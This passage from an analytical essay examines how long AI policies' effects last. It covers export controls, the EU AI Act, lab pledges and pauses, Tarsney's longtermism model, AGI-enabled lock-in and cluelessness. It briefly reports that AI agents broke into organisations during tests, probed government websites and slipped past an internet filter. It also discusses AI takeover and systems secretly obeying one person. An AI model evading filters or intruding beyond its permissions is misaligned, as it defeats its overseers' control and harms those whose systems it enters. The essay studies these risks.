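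Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese factories could not yet fully replace foreign chips either. In June 2025 an American official in charge of the controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

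Schneider and Mittelsteadt had thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly as good as Nvidia's "absent tighter export controls". The controls did tighten, so China's slower progress is consistent with their forecast and is some evidence that the tightening worked. But the Dutch government had kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, so the slower progress cannot be due entirely to the rules of 2022 and 2023.

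In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the policy and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than those it had previously allowed. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is more than four times Huawei's estimated output for 2025 and more than six times the central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a year. But none of the approved chips had shipped by then, so the relaxation had added nothing to China's computing power, and Nvidia later said that it had stopped H200 shipments to China. Judging the relaxation by licences alone would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

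### How much of the gap the controls explain

Epoch AI found at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A rough calculation shows how this compares with the shortage of chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on the computing power used to train it, and that the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year. A developer with a fifth as much computing power is then behind by

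$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 4.5} \approx 1.07 \text{ years}$$

or about 13 months. The measured lag is only a little over half of that, so Chinese developers seem to be making up much of the difference in other ways. They may train more efficiently, learn from published research or from the answers of American models, or put a larger share of their chips into a few projects. The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters, though, and a country's total computing power is a poor guide to what any one company uses.

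The controls caused only part of the shortage. American companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese companies have, and would probably have led without the controls. If China would otherwise have had a third as much computing power as the United States (an invented figure), the same formula gives a lag of about nine months, so the controls would account for roughly four of the 13 months. Those four months could determine who first builds a decisive system if the race is close, but could easily have no lasting effect if nothing depends on who is first.

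The export controls may affect chipmaking for longer. By making Nvidia's chips harder to get in China, they draw customers and research to Chinese substitutes. Huawei gained a home market that Nvidia would otherwise have dominated. But China had been subsidising its chip industry through a national fund since 2014, and its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was already producing fairly advanced chips in the summer of 2022, so the controls probably sped up a programme that would have existed anyway. If Chinese chips eventually match Nvidia's and nobody outside China can restrict them, the effect on China's chip industry could outlast the shortages that the controls caused.

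Enforcement has often lagged far behind the rules. Schneider and Mittelsteadt pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent banned chips in overseas data centres. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to address this. Its agents had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. The New York Times reported that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, though the Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

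The politics changed only after a scandal. In late October the Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within a month the government had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and House leaders of both parties were supporting new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If it passes, the strictest version of a four-year-old policy will be due in large part to an unplanned event, as in Arthur's models.

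### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It barely covered general-purpose models, so legislators had to add a chapter on them during negotiations. The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

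These duties began to apply in August 2025. Shortly before that, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter must write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each of their riskiest models.

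Some of this work was new, but it is hard to say how much. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and Meta, had already promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, about three weeks after it signed the European chapter. The timing suggests that the AI Act mattered. But California was also about to pass SB 53, and a company that has to write a framework for the EU can reuse most of it in California. Because the three policies covered nearly the same ground within 18 months, any one of them could be repealed with little visible effect, and nobody can say which one led companies to publish frameworks.

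Companies' explanations can mislead too. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about the use of Europeans' data for training and Europe's privacy law, which predates the AI Act, though people often cite the decision as an effect of that Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation. That is a serious threat, but the Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time for a contested investigation to finish.

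The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from the same date in August but were postponed. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and businesses and several governments asked for more time. The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, delayed most of these rules to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

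A legal duty can change behaviour before it applies, because companies prepare for it. Some European employers probably checked their hiring software in 2025 because they expected the rule in 2026. The postponement cut that effect short and benefited the companies that had waited. It may also make the next deadline less believable. If a biased system rejects a worker in 2027, applying the rule later, even unchanged, will not restore the protection that worker lost.

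### Promises and pauses

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough under its own rules. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception is large because if two companies are level and each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, neither will pause, and a close race is when both will be under the most pressure to cut corners.

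This supports the view that competition weakens pledges over time. Anthropic was the laboratory most closely associated with a conditional pause, and it kept the promise for about 29 months without publicly having to act on it. SB 53 had taken effect in January but did not prevent the change, because the law lets developers revise their frameworks.

The policy did change Anthropic's conduct in smaller ways while it lasted. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and with filters meant to stop the model from helping people make biological weapons. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which the policy required these measures. Anthropic might have added the filters without a written rule, but because of the rule it knew in advance what to build and by when.

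Some AI companies paused part of their work in the summer of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. After some of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI suspended most training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this decision to an agent that slipped past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a release planned for October.

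No law required any of these pauses, and competition was as fierce as in February. Incidents can evidently change companies' conduct when promises have failed to. To keep a pledge, a company must give up something valuable to prevent a harm that may never happen. By August the harm had happened, and executives had to explain it to customers, regulators and their own staff. Fear of lawsuits or stricter laws may have influenced them as much as concern about safety.

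The two-week pause also put a developer only about 1% behind, at the growth rate of 30% a year used earlier, so it is little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year. The pauses also don't show that pledges work, since Anthropic paused some training six months after it had withdrawn its promise to do so.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), updated the day before the signing, says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they choose,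 and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The accord's outside auditor would not solve that problem if the company picks the auditor.

The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024 give some idea of what to expect from later promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%. A low score can mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which is sometimes sensible in security. But a promise puts very little pressure on a company if outsiders can't tell whether it was kept.

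### What four years can show

None of these policies has visibly changed the long-run course of AI, and a determinist might count this as four pieces of evidence that *q*, the probability that a rule makes a difference at a decisive moment, is zero. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that someone gives even odds to *q* being zero or 10%, and that each policy has already faced one decisive moment. If *q* is 10%, the chance that none of the four made a difference is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If *q* is zero, it is 100%. The observer should therefore raise the probability that *q* is zero from 50% to

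$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.66} \approx 60\%$$

Even that is too much, because most of these policies have probably not faced a decisive moment yet. If no such moment came in the four cases counted as failures, they would give the observer no evidence about *q*.

The record is more useful for estimating how quickly a rejected rule returns. California enacted a transparency law a year after the veto of SB 1047, and its next governor has promised the audits that bill would have required. Trump restored a voluntary form of testing before release less than 17 months after he revoked Biden's order. So for prominent AI rules, the gap between passing a measure now and leaving it to a later government may be smaller than the 30 points in the worked example. But these are a few well-known cases, and people are more likely to notice proposals that return than ones that don't. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, for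 example, is not in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Politicians and companies weakened, postponed or withdrew the most contested measures, such as audits, fines and the promise to pause. But the wording of the 10²⁶-operation threshold passed almost unchanged from a revoked order to a vetoed bill and then into two state laws. Freitas-Groff's explanation would predict this, since few voters have an opinion about such a threshold.

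## Do the effects fade over very long periods?

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may stay in state law for decades, but hardly anyone would expect it to matter in the year 3000. Critics of long-range planning argue that nearly everything people do now will eventually make no difference, because someone will undo the result or someone else would have produced it anyway. This is the washing-out objection. These critics often make an exception for human extinction. If they are right, an AI rule can affect the distant future only by changing the risk of extinction.

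### A constant rate of fading

Suppose that a policy makes the world better by *v* in every year that its effect lasts, and that each year there is a constant chance *r* that some event nullifies the difference it made. The expected benefit is *v* in the first year, *v*(1 − *r*) in the second, and so on. The expected total is

$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

An effect that starts at *v* a year and fades at 1% a year adds up to 100*v*, even if civilisation lasts for ever. If it fades at 10% a year, it adds up to only 10*v*. At the 1% rate, 63% of the total comes within a century and 99% within about 460 years.

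People can end the difference by repealing the policy where they had adopted it, or by adopting it where they had rejected it. If the yearly chance is 1% for repeal and 4% for later adoption, *r* is 5% and the total is 20*v*. Making repeal impossible would raise the total only to 25*v*, because a later government would probably have adopted the policy anyway.

Nobody knows *r* exactly, and this uncertainty raises the expected total. If *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the expected total is the average of 100*v* and 10*v*, or 55*v*. Averaging the two rates first would give 5.5%, and a total of about 18*v*. Most of the expected value comes from cases where the effects fade slowly. A mixture of fast and slow fading might also explain why the gap between Freitas-Groff's passed and failed policies narrowed early and then levelled off.

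### Why extinction looks different

The effect of extinction does not seem to fade, because no later legislature can reverse it. If people survive, their civilisation might last for millions of years.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If people died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as 50%, the probability that it stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Someone who thinks that one civilisation is as good as another should then value the long-run benefit of preventing extinction at a quarter of what they had assumed. (The deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad either way.)

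The exception also covers less of AI policy than people often assume. MacAskill thinks that if AI systems took control and killed everyone, they would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks that preventing this would improve the very long run must therefore believe that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. They are then already comparing the quality of two possible futures, so they need a further reason to refuse to compare a free human society with a permanent dictatorship.

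### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests whether the fading of effects over time defeats longtermism, the view that people should choose mainly by the effects of their actions on the far future. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is vitamin A supplements, which save a life for about $3,000. The money would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research that lowers the risk of extinction, for example from new pathogens.

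Tarsney deliberately picks numbers that are unfavourable to the research. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for the next 1,000 years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In the steady-state version of the model, people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year. The expected benefit of the research is therefore 6 billion × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 0.00012 healthy years per year. To match the supplements, the total has to reach 10,000:

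$$\frac{0.00012}{r} = 10{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 0.000000012$$

For extinction, a nullifying event is either a later catastrophe that would have killed everyone anyway or the arrival of a new civilisation to replace the lost one. The research is the better choice only if such events happen less than about once in 83 million years. (Tarsney also ignores effects after 500 million years, when the sun may make Earth uninhabitable, but this barely changes the result.) Tarsney thinks another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that threshold, so the research is probably the worse choice.

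The result depends heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the future civilisation produces 100 times as much value each year as today's, the break-even rate of nullifying events rises to 0.006 a year. The research is then the better choice if such events happen less than about once every 170 years.

In the growth version, people begin to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. They fill an expanding sphere, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people on average. With the pessimistic figure for the research, the break-even rate is now 0.000135 per year, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks this rate is at the high end of what is plausible, so the research may well be the better choice.

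Small changes in *r* have an enormous effect in this version, because when value grows with the cube of time, the total is proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty t^3 e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{6}{r^4}$$

Dividing *r* by 10 therefore multiplies the total by 10,000. In Tarsney's results, the research is worth about three times as much as the supplements when *r* is 0.0001, and about 33,000 times as much when *r* is 0.00001.

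But this growth adds almost nothing to the value of an effect that fades as fast as an ordinary law's. When *r* is 1%, the research is worth about a millionth as much as the supplements in both versions, because a nullifying event almost always comes before people have settled many stars. The 50-year half-life that Freitas-Groff estimated for state policies corresponds to about 1.4% a year. Tarsney expects the effects of institutional reforms to fade faster than those of preventing extinction, since people can undo a reform, or adopt it later if it fails at first. His model therefore supports the washing-out objection for the direct effects of most AI laws.

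### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Tarsney asks how much credence a cautious person should give to the favourable cases, without settling on a value for *r*. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that people will settle the stars, and, if they do, one chance in 1,000 that *r* is no more than one in a million. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the supplements, even with the pessimistic figure for what $1 million achieves. If there is also one chance in a million that future people will use whole stars to power vast numbers of happy simulated minds, the research is worth about 160 billion times as much.

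These results make Tarsney uneasy because most of the research's advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A person who follows the calculation would let about 333 people die for a chance that small. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to doubt the method, an objection known as fanaticism. On more optimistic assumptions, the crucial probability might be closer to one in 100 million. Tarsney concludes that fading is a serious problem for longtermism but does not defeat it, provided that people are willing to act on such small probabilities.

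Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry (2022) point out in a critique that fading in the model begins only after 1,000 years, and they doubt that a sceptic would accept this. The assumption is fairly reasonable for extinction, because people who die out in 2040 will still be extinct in 3040 unless something replaces them. It would be absurd for an audit rule, because an effect with a 1% chance of ending each year has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years.

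Friedman and colleagues also argue that the case for preventing extinction depends little on the far future. If 7 billion people each have 40 healthy years left, extinction would take 280 billion healthy years from them. (The critique gives 28 billion, which seems to be an error.) This is 28 million times the benefit of the supplements, so $1 million does more good spent on prevention than on supplements if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 28 million. An AI policy that meets this threshold is worth having even if all its other effects vanish within a century.

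### The evidence from history

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that the long run should decide fewer choices than longtermists suppose. One of his reasons is that effects shrink quickly, which he calls "rapid diminution". (He uses "washing out" for a different problem, in which good and bad effects that nobody can predict cancel out.)

His most striking evidence comes from research on bombed places in Japan and Vietnam, which found no remaining effect on population, poverty or consumption about half a century later, according to Harris's summary of the paper. If the effects of destroying a city can fade that much in 50 years, an audit requirement seems unlikely to have much effect after 500.

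Some effects do last longer. The economist Nathan Nunn found that the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade are poorer today. But Thorstad thinks such findings give longtermists little support, because there are few well-established cases, some have other explanations, and most involve events that were already enormous at the time. The economist Morgan Kelly has shown that many results of this kind could be statistical noise, since neighbouring places tend to be alike whatever happened in their past.

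The bombing studies are limited too, because they compare places within one country and so cannot detect an effect that the whole country shares. Japan's cities regained their old populations, but its constitution, which American officials drafted after the same war, has not been amended since it took effect in 1947. The cities recovered because the harbours, roads and surviving residents that had made them prosper were still there. Nothing comparable pushed Japan to restore its old constitution, and amending the new one requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament and a referendum.

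Even so, nobody has observed a modern institution for more than a few centuries, and persistence over 80 years is weak evidence about the next 10,000. Thorstad's example of a project with reliable long-run value is the search for asteroids that might hit Earth. It works because astronomers can predict orbits far ahead and because a large enough impact could cause extinction. Researchers have no comparable way to predict the effects of AI policy.

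### Could institutions stop fading?

All this evidence comes from a world in which people grow old, change their minds and overthrow their rulers. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove these causes of change, so that *r* might fall almost to zero for some institutions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

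Governments have usually fallen because of foreign invasion, the death of a ruler, internal rebellion, or new technologies that favoured different values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the war. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether any of these causes could still bring down a dominant institution that relied on AI systems instead of human officials and soldiers.

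The institution would have to preserve its aims exactly. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new problem. An AI system that had discussed the aims with the founders at length could answer such questions directly, and engineers could store it without loss. If each stored copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupt between inspections, the chance that most copies are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

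The institution would also need AI systems that faithfully pursue those aims. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. Its AI systems would not have to be more intelligent than people, or as cheap to build as unsafe ones, so engineers could take their time testing each one. If engineers never learn to control AI, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to end up in charge.

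AI systems that keep learning might gradually change their goals. The institution could guard against this by restarting the original version whenever a hard question arose. It could explain the question to several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. It could even forbid research into ideas that might change the systems' values, though that would halt much of human progress.

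Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it controlled most of the world's economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society willing to stagnate could last for millions of years on Earth. They think a trillion years is probably possible, unless aliens intervene. They are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal than about storing information or fighting off rivals. They argue only that such long-lasting institutions are feasible, and accept that almost nobody may want to create one they could not later change.

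Holden Karnofsky argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in. In a later Cold Takes post, *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he admits that the argument is incomplete and calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill takes the idea of an AI-enforced constitution from Finnveden and colleagues. He compares it to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty, if each could check that the other's military and police systems were built to obey the treaty.

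He then describes ways people could keep control themselves. Medicine might greatly extend their lives, or they might copy their minds into computers. MacAskill suggests that Stalin, with this technology, could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A long life alone might not help a dictator much, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, so a very long life would matter mainly to one whose AI soldiers could not rebel.

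Rulers might also design their successors. Young people's disagreements with their parents have been an important source of moral change. But AI developers can choose their systems' goals, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's. A dictator would not need secret police if all his subjects sincerely approved of him. Even in a free society, parents might unintentionally end moral progress by giving their children the accepted morality of the day. Adults might also alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

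Permanent control is easier if fewer things can disrupt it. A single world power would face no foreign rivals. And if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, new technologies will stop upsetting the balance of power.

Space settlement could preserve a division of power even without a single ruler. Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend, but if they are much easier to defend than to attack, the first group to settle one may keep it indefinitely. The final distribution of resources would then depend largely on how people first divided the stars, whether by an auction, a treaty or a race. MacAskill thinks this division could happen surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. One minute of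 that output is more than 30 million times the energy humanity uses in a year, so his timing depends on AI causing an extraordinary industrial boom.

### How ten years can become for ever

A group that wants permanent control does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years. They use that time to develop the means to stay in power for another 20 years, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

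A hypothetical example shows how this differs from ordinary persistence. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power at each stage, and the first stage lasts ten years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. Ten stages would last 10,230 years in total, and the leaders would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of keeping power through all of them. If they instead faced a 10% risk every decade, their chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

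If each stage lasts twice as long as the previous one and is 90% as likely to be reached, it adds 1.8 times as much to the expected total. *v*/*r* then no longer limits the total, which keeps growing until something outside the model stops it, such as the end of usable energy.

The regime in this example still falls eventually, because it faces a 10% risk at every stage. For it to last forever, its leaders must also make each stage safer than the one before. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance that they never lose power is about 81%.

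MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have begun such a process without knowing it. Their constitution has protected some of their values, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States develops very advanced AI first and builds those values into permanent institutions, decisions from 1787 will have shaped the distant future. This is possible, but the US constitution is one of the few old constitutions that have survived, and the drafters of the others presumably hoped theirs would last as long.

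### How much the reply depends on

The reply depends on AGI, or something close to it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of his essay, MacAskill puts the chance that AI will begin improving itself explosively within ten years at more than one in three. The spread of AGI forecasts suggests that many informed people would give a lower figure. A later date would not make permanent institutions less feasible, but it would give the effects of rules passed in 2026 more time to fade before anyone could use such institutions.

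Somebody must also want permanence. MacAskill points out that rulers have often tried to destroy rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Rulers who expected to live for centuries would have an even stronger reason to hold on to power. But most rulers, even those who want to crush their opponents, would probably want to keep the right to change their own minds, in which case their regime might last while its policies kept changing.

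Competition could also break up a locked-in world. One reader of MacAskill's summary asks whether several permanent powers with conflicting values would fight, leaving natural selection to determine which survived. A power that refused to change might well lose to one that could adapt. This objection is strong if several powers have similar strength and attack is easy, but much weaker if one power already dominates or if defence is so easy that weak powers can survive.

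The link to present policy is the least certain part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will be able to build a permanent institution this century, a 20% chance that somebody then does, and a 1% chance that a rule passed now changes what that institution is like. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If the rule's effect lasts for a million years in that case and for 100 years otherwise, its expected duration is

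$$0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.999 \times 100 \approx 1{,}100 \text{ years}$$

About ten elevenths of the expected duration comes from the one-in-1,000 chance of a permanent effect. If the rule's chance of changing the institution is 0.01% instead of 1%, the permanent case adds only 10 years to the expected duration, and the ordinary effects matter more. All these numbers are invented, and no historical record would show whether 1% or 0.01% is the better estimate.

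Still, one in 1,000 is far higher than the probabilities that trouble Tarsney, and people routinely insure against risks of that size. His donor has only $1 million, whereas a government may regulate the company that first builds AGI, or buy AI for its own army. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue more generally in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. The problem of fanaticism is therefore less severe for the American government than for a charity, though a small state with no influence over frontier developers still faces it.

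Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, about two thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, and the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, would have fallen by only about 18%. He bases the estimate on his judgement of the arguments and offers no calculation. The estimate also doesn't mean that people now control a third of the future, because uncertainty can be settled by events nobody controls, such as a coin toss.

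### Policies against entrenchment

If permanent control is possible, policies that stop a small group from gaining it are the best candidates for a very long-lasting effect. A government could require developers to test whether AI systems secretly obey one person, and require the same test before its army or police use them. It could also divide control of its most powerful systems among several institutions, so that no single official could turn the systems against the other institutions. California's planned audits could include this test, though the state has no authority over the AI systems that the American military uses.

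Postponing entrenchment may not be enough to have a lasting effect. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that some group makes its control permanent. The chance of avoiding this for 50 years is about 36%. A policy that halves the risk for the first ten years raises that figure to 40%, but over 500 years the chance is close to zero with or without the policy. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Preventing entrenchment for a decade therefore has a lasting effect only if people use the time to reduce the risk permanently, or to make sure that whatever becomes permanent is better.

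Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those people endorse, such as democratic votes. AI systems might, for example, prevent anyone from cancelling elections. This could protect freedom for a very long time, but it would also preserve its designers' mistakes. An AI system that enforced the American constitution as its drafters understood it in 1787 would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. The designers of a permanent protection for democracy would have to decide who counts as a voter, and later generations might find that decision just as shocking.

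Safety policies can also make entrenchment easier. MacAskill expects governments in a period of very rapid change to want widespread surveillance, partly to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. Restricting the most capable AI to a single government project could slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would give the project's leaders great power over everyone else. Either measure might help a regime stay in power for a decade, and it could use that time to secure its hold on the next two.

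Opponents have their best chance during that first decade. In the example where the leaders' risk of losing power halves at each stage, raising only the first decade's risk from 10% to 50% cuts their chance of permanent rule from 81% to 45%. A legislature that grants emergency powers over AI could make them expire after two years unless both houses vote to renew them. It could also keep the courts and the army's AI systems out of the control of whoever holds those powers.

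## Can anyone tell whether the long-run effect will be good?

An emergency law on AI that expires after two years might stop a president from using AI to stay in power. It might also leave the government unable to stop a terrorist in the third year. Either effect could be permanent, but a legislator who can't tell which is more likely can't use the long-run effects to decide how to vote, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

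### Effects that nobody could foresee

The philosopher James Lenman made the problem well known in 2000 with a story about a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that every act has consequences for as long as there are people, and that nobody can foresee more than a tiny part of them. He concluded that a theory that judges acts by all their consequences must be wrong, because a moral theory has to guide people.

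Trivial acts have such consequences too. Suppose a man stops on his way home to help an old woman across the road. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that the two of them then delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. A few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of the man's stop. The effects therefore don't shrink like ripples on a pond, as some philosophers had hoped. (They can keep changing who exists even if a country's laws and wealth return to what they would have been.)

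An act's unforeseen effects don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 of them, each independently and equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero. That distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. A visible benefit of one unit will therefore hardly ever determine whether the act turns out well.

Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. She nevertheless thinks it is harmless, because people have to choose by expected results, not actual ones. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The two stories deserve the same probability, so they cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping her with that of walking past. Helping her is then better because of the benefit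 we can foresee.

Greaves's argument assumes that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give both the same probability. Lenman rejects that rule, which is known to give different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. For a book of unknown colour, the chance of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours including red. Greaves accepts that the rule fails in general, but argues that some restricted version must be right, because doctors rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that she cannot separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

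An online essay that borrows the title of Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, defends expected value without relying on any such rule. The essayist argues that anyone who thinks a possible future Hitler counts against saving a child has to show that he is more likely to be born if the child lives. Lenman had objected that total ignorance about enormous stakes is nothing like knowing that there are no stakes. The essayist agrees that people should feel much worse about the ignorance and try hard to learn more, but thinks they should still save the child if they can't.

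### Reasons on both sides

AI policy often raises a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. It arises when people have some reason to think one option's further effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, because the children grow up and have children, and because parents may have fewer babies when more of them survive. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a larger population is good for the world. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, their arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance. Greaves says that large government decisions, such as going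 to war or raising taxes to pay for schools, have the same structure.

### A one-year slowdown

Suppose Congress made American developers delay each of their most powerful models by a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most prominent recent argument for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he does not propose this exact policy. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over machines across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

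Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models weren't yet capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not study those problems in them. Today's models are capable of both, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown would also give the public longer to decide how it wants people to use AI.

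Rivals could use a year's delay to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI put the average lead at seven months. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a year's delay would turn a seven-month lead into a five-month deficit. But they might slow down, because they learn from American research and would have less of it to learn from.

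Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by making frontier models harder to steal or copy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China could remove the difficulty by slowing down too, but that looks unlikely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold China back.

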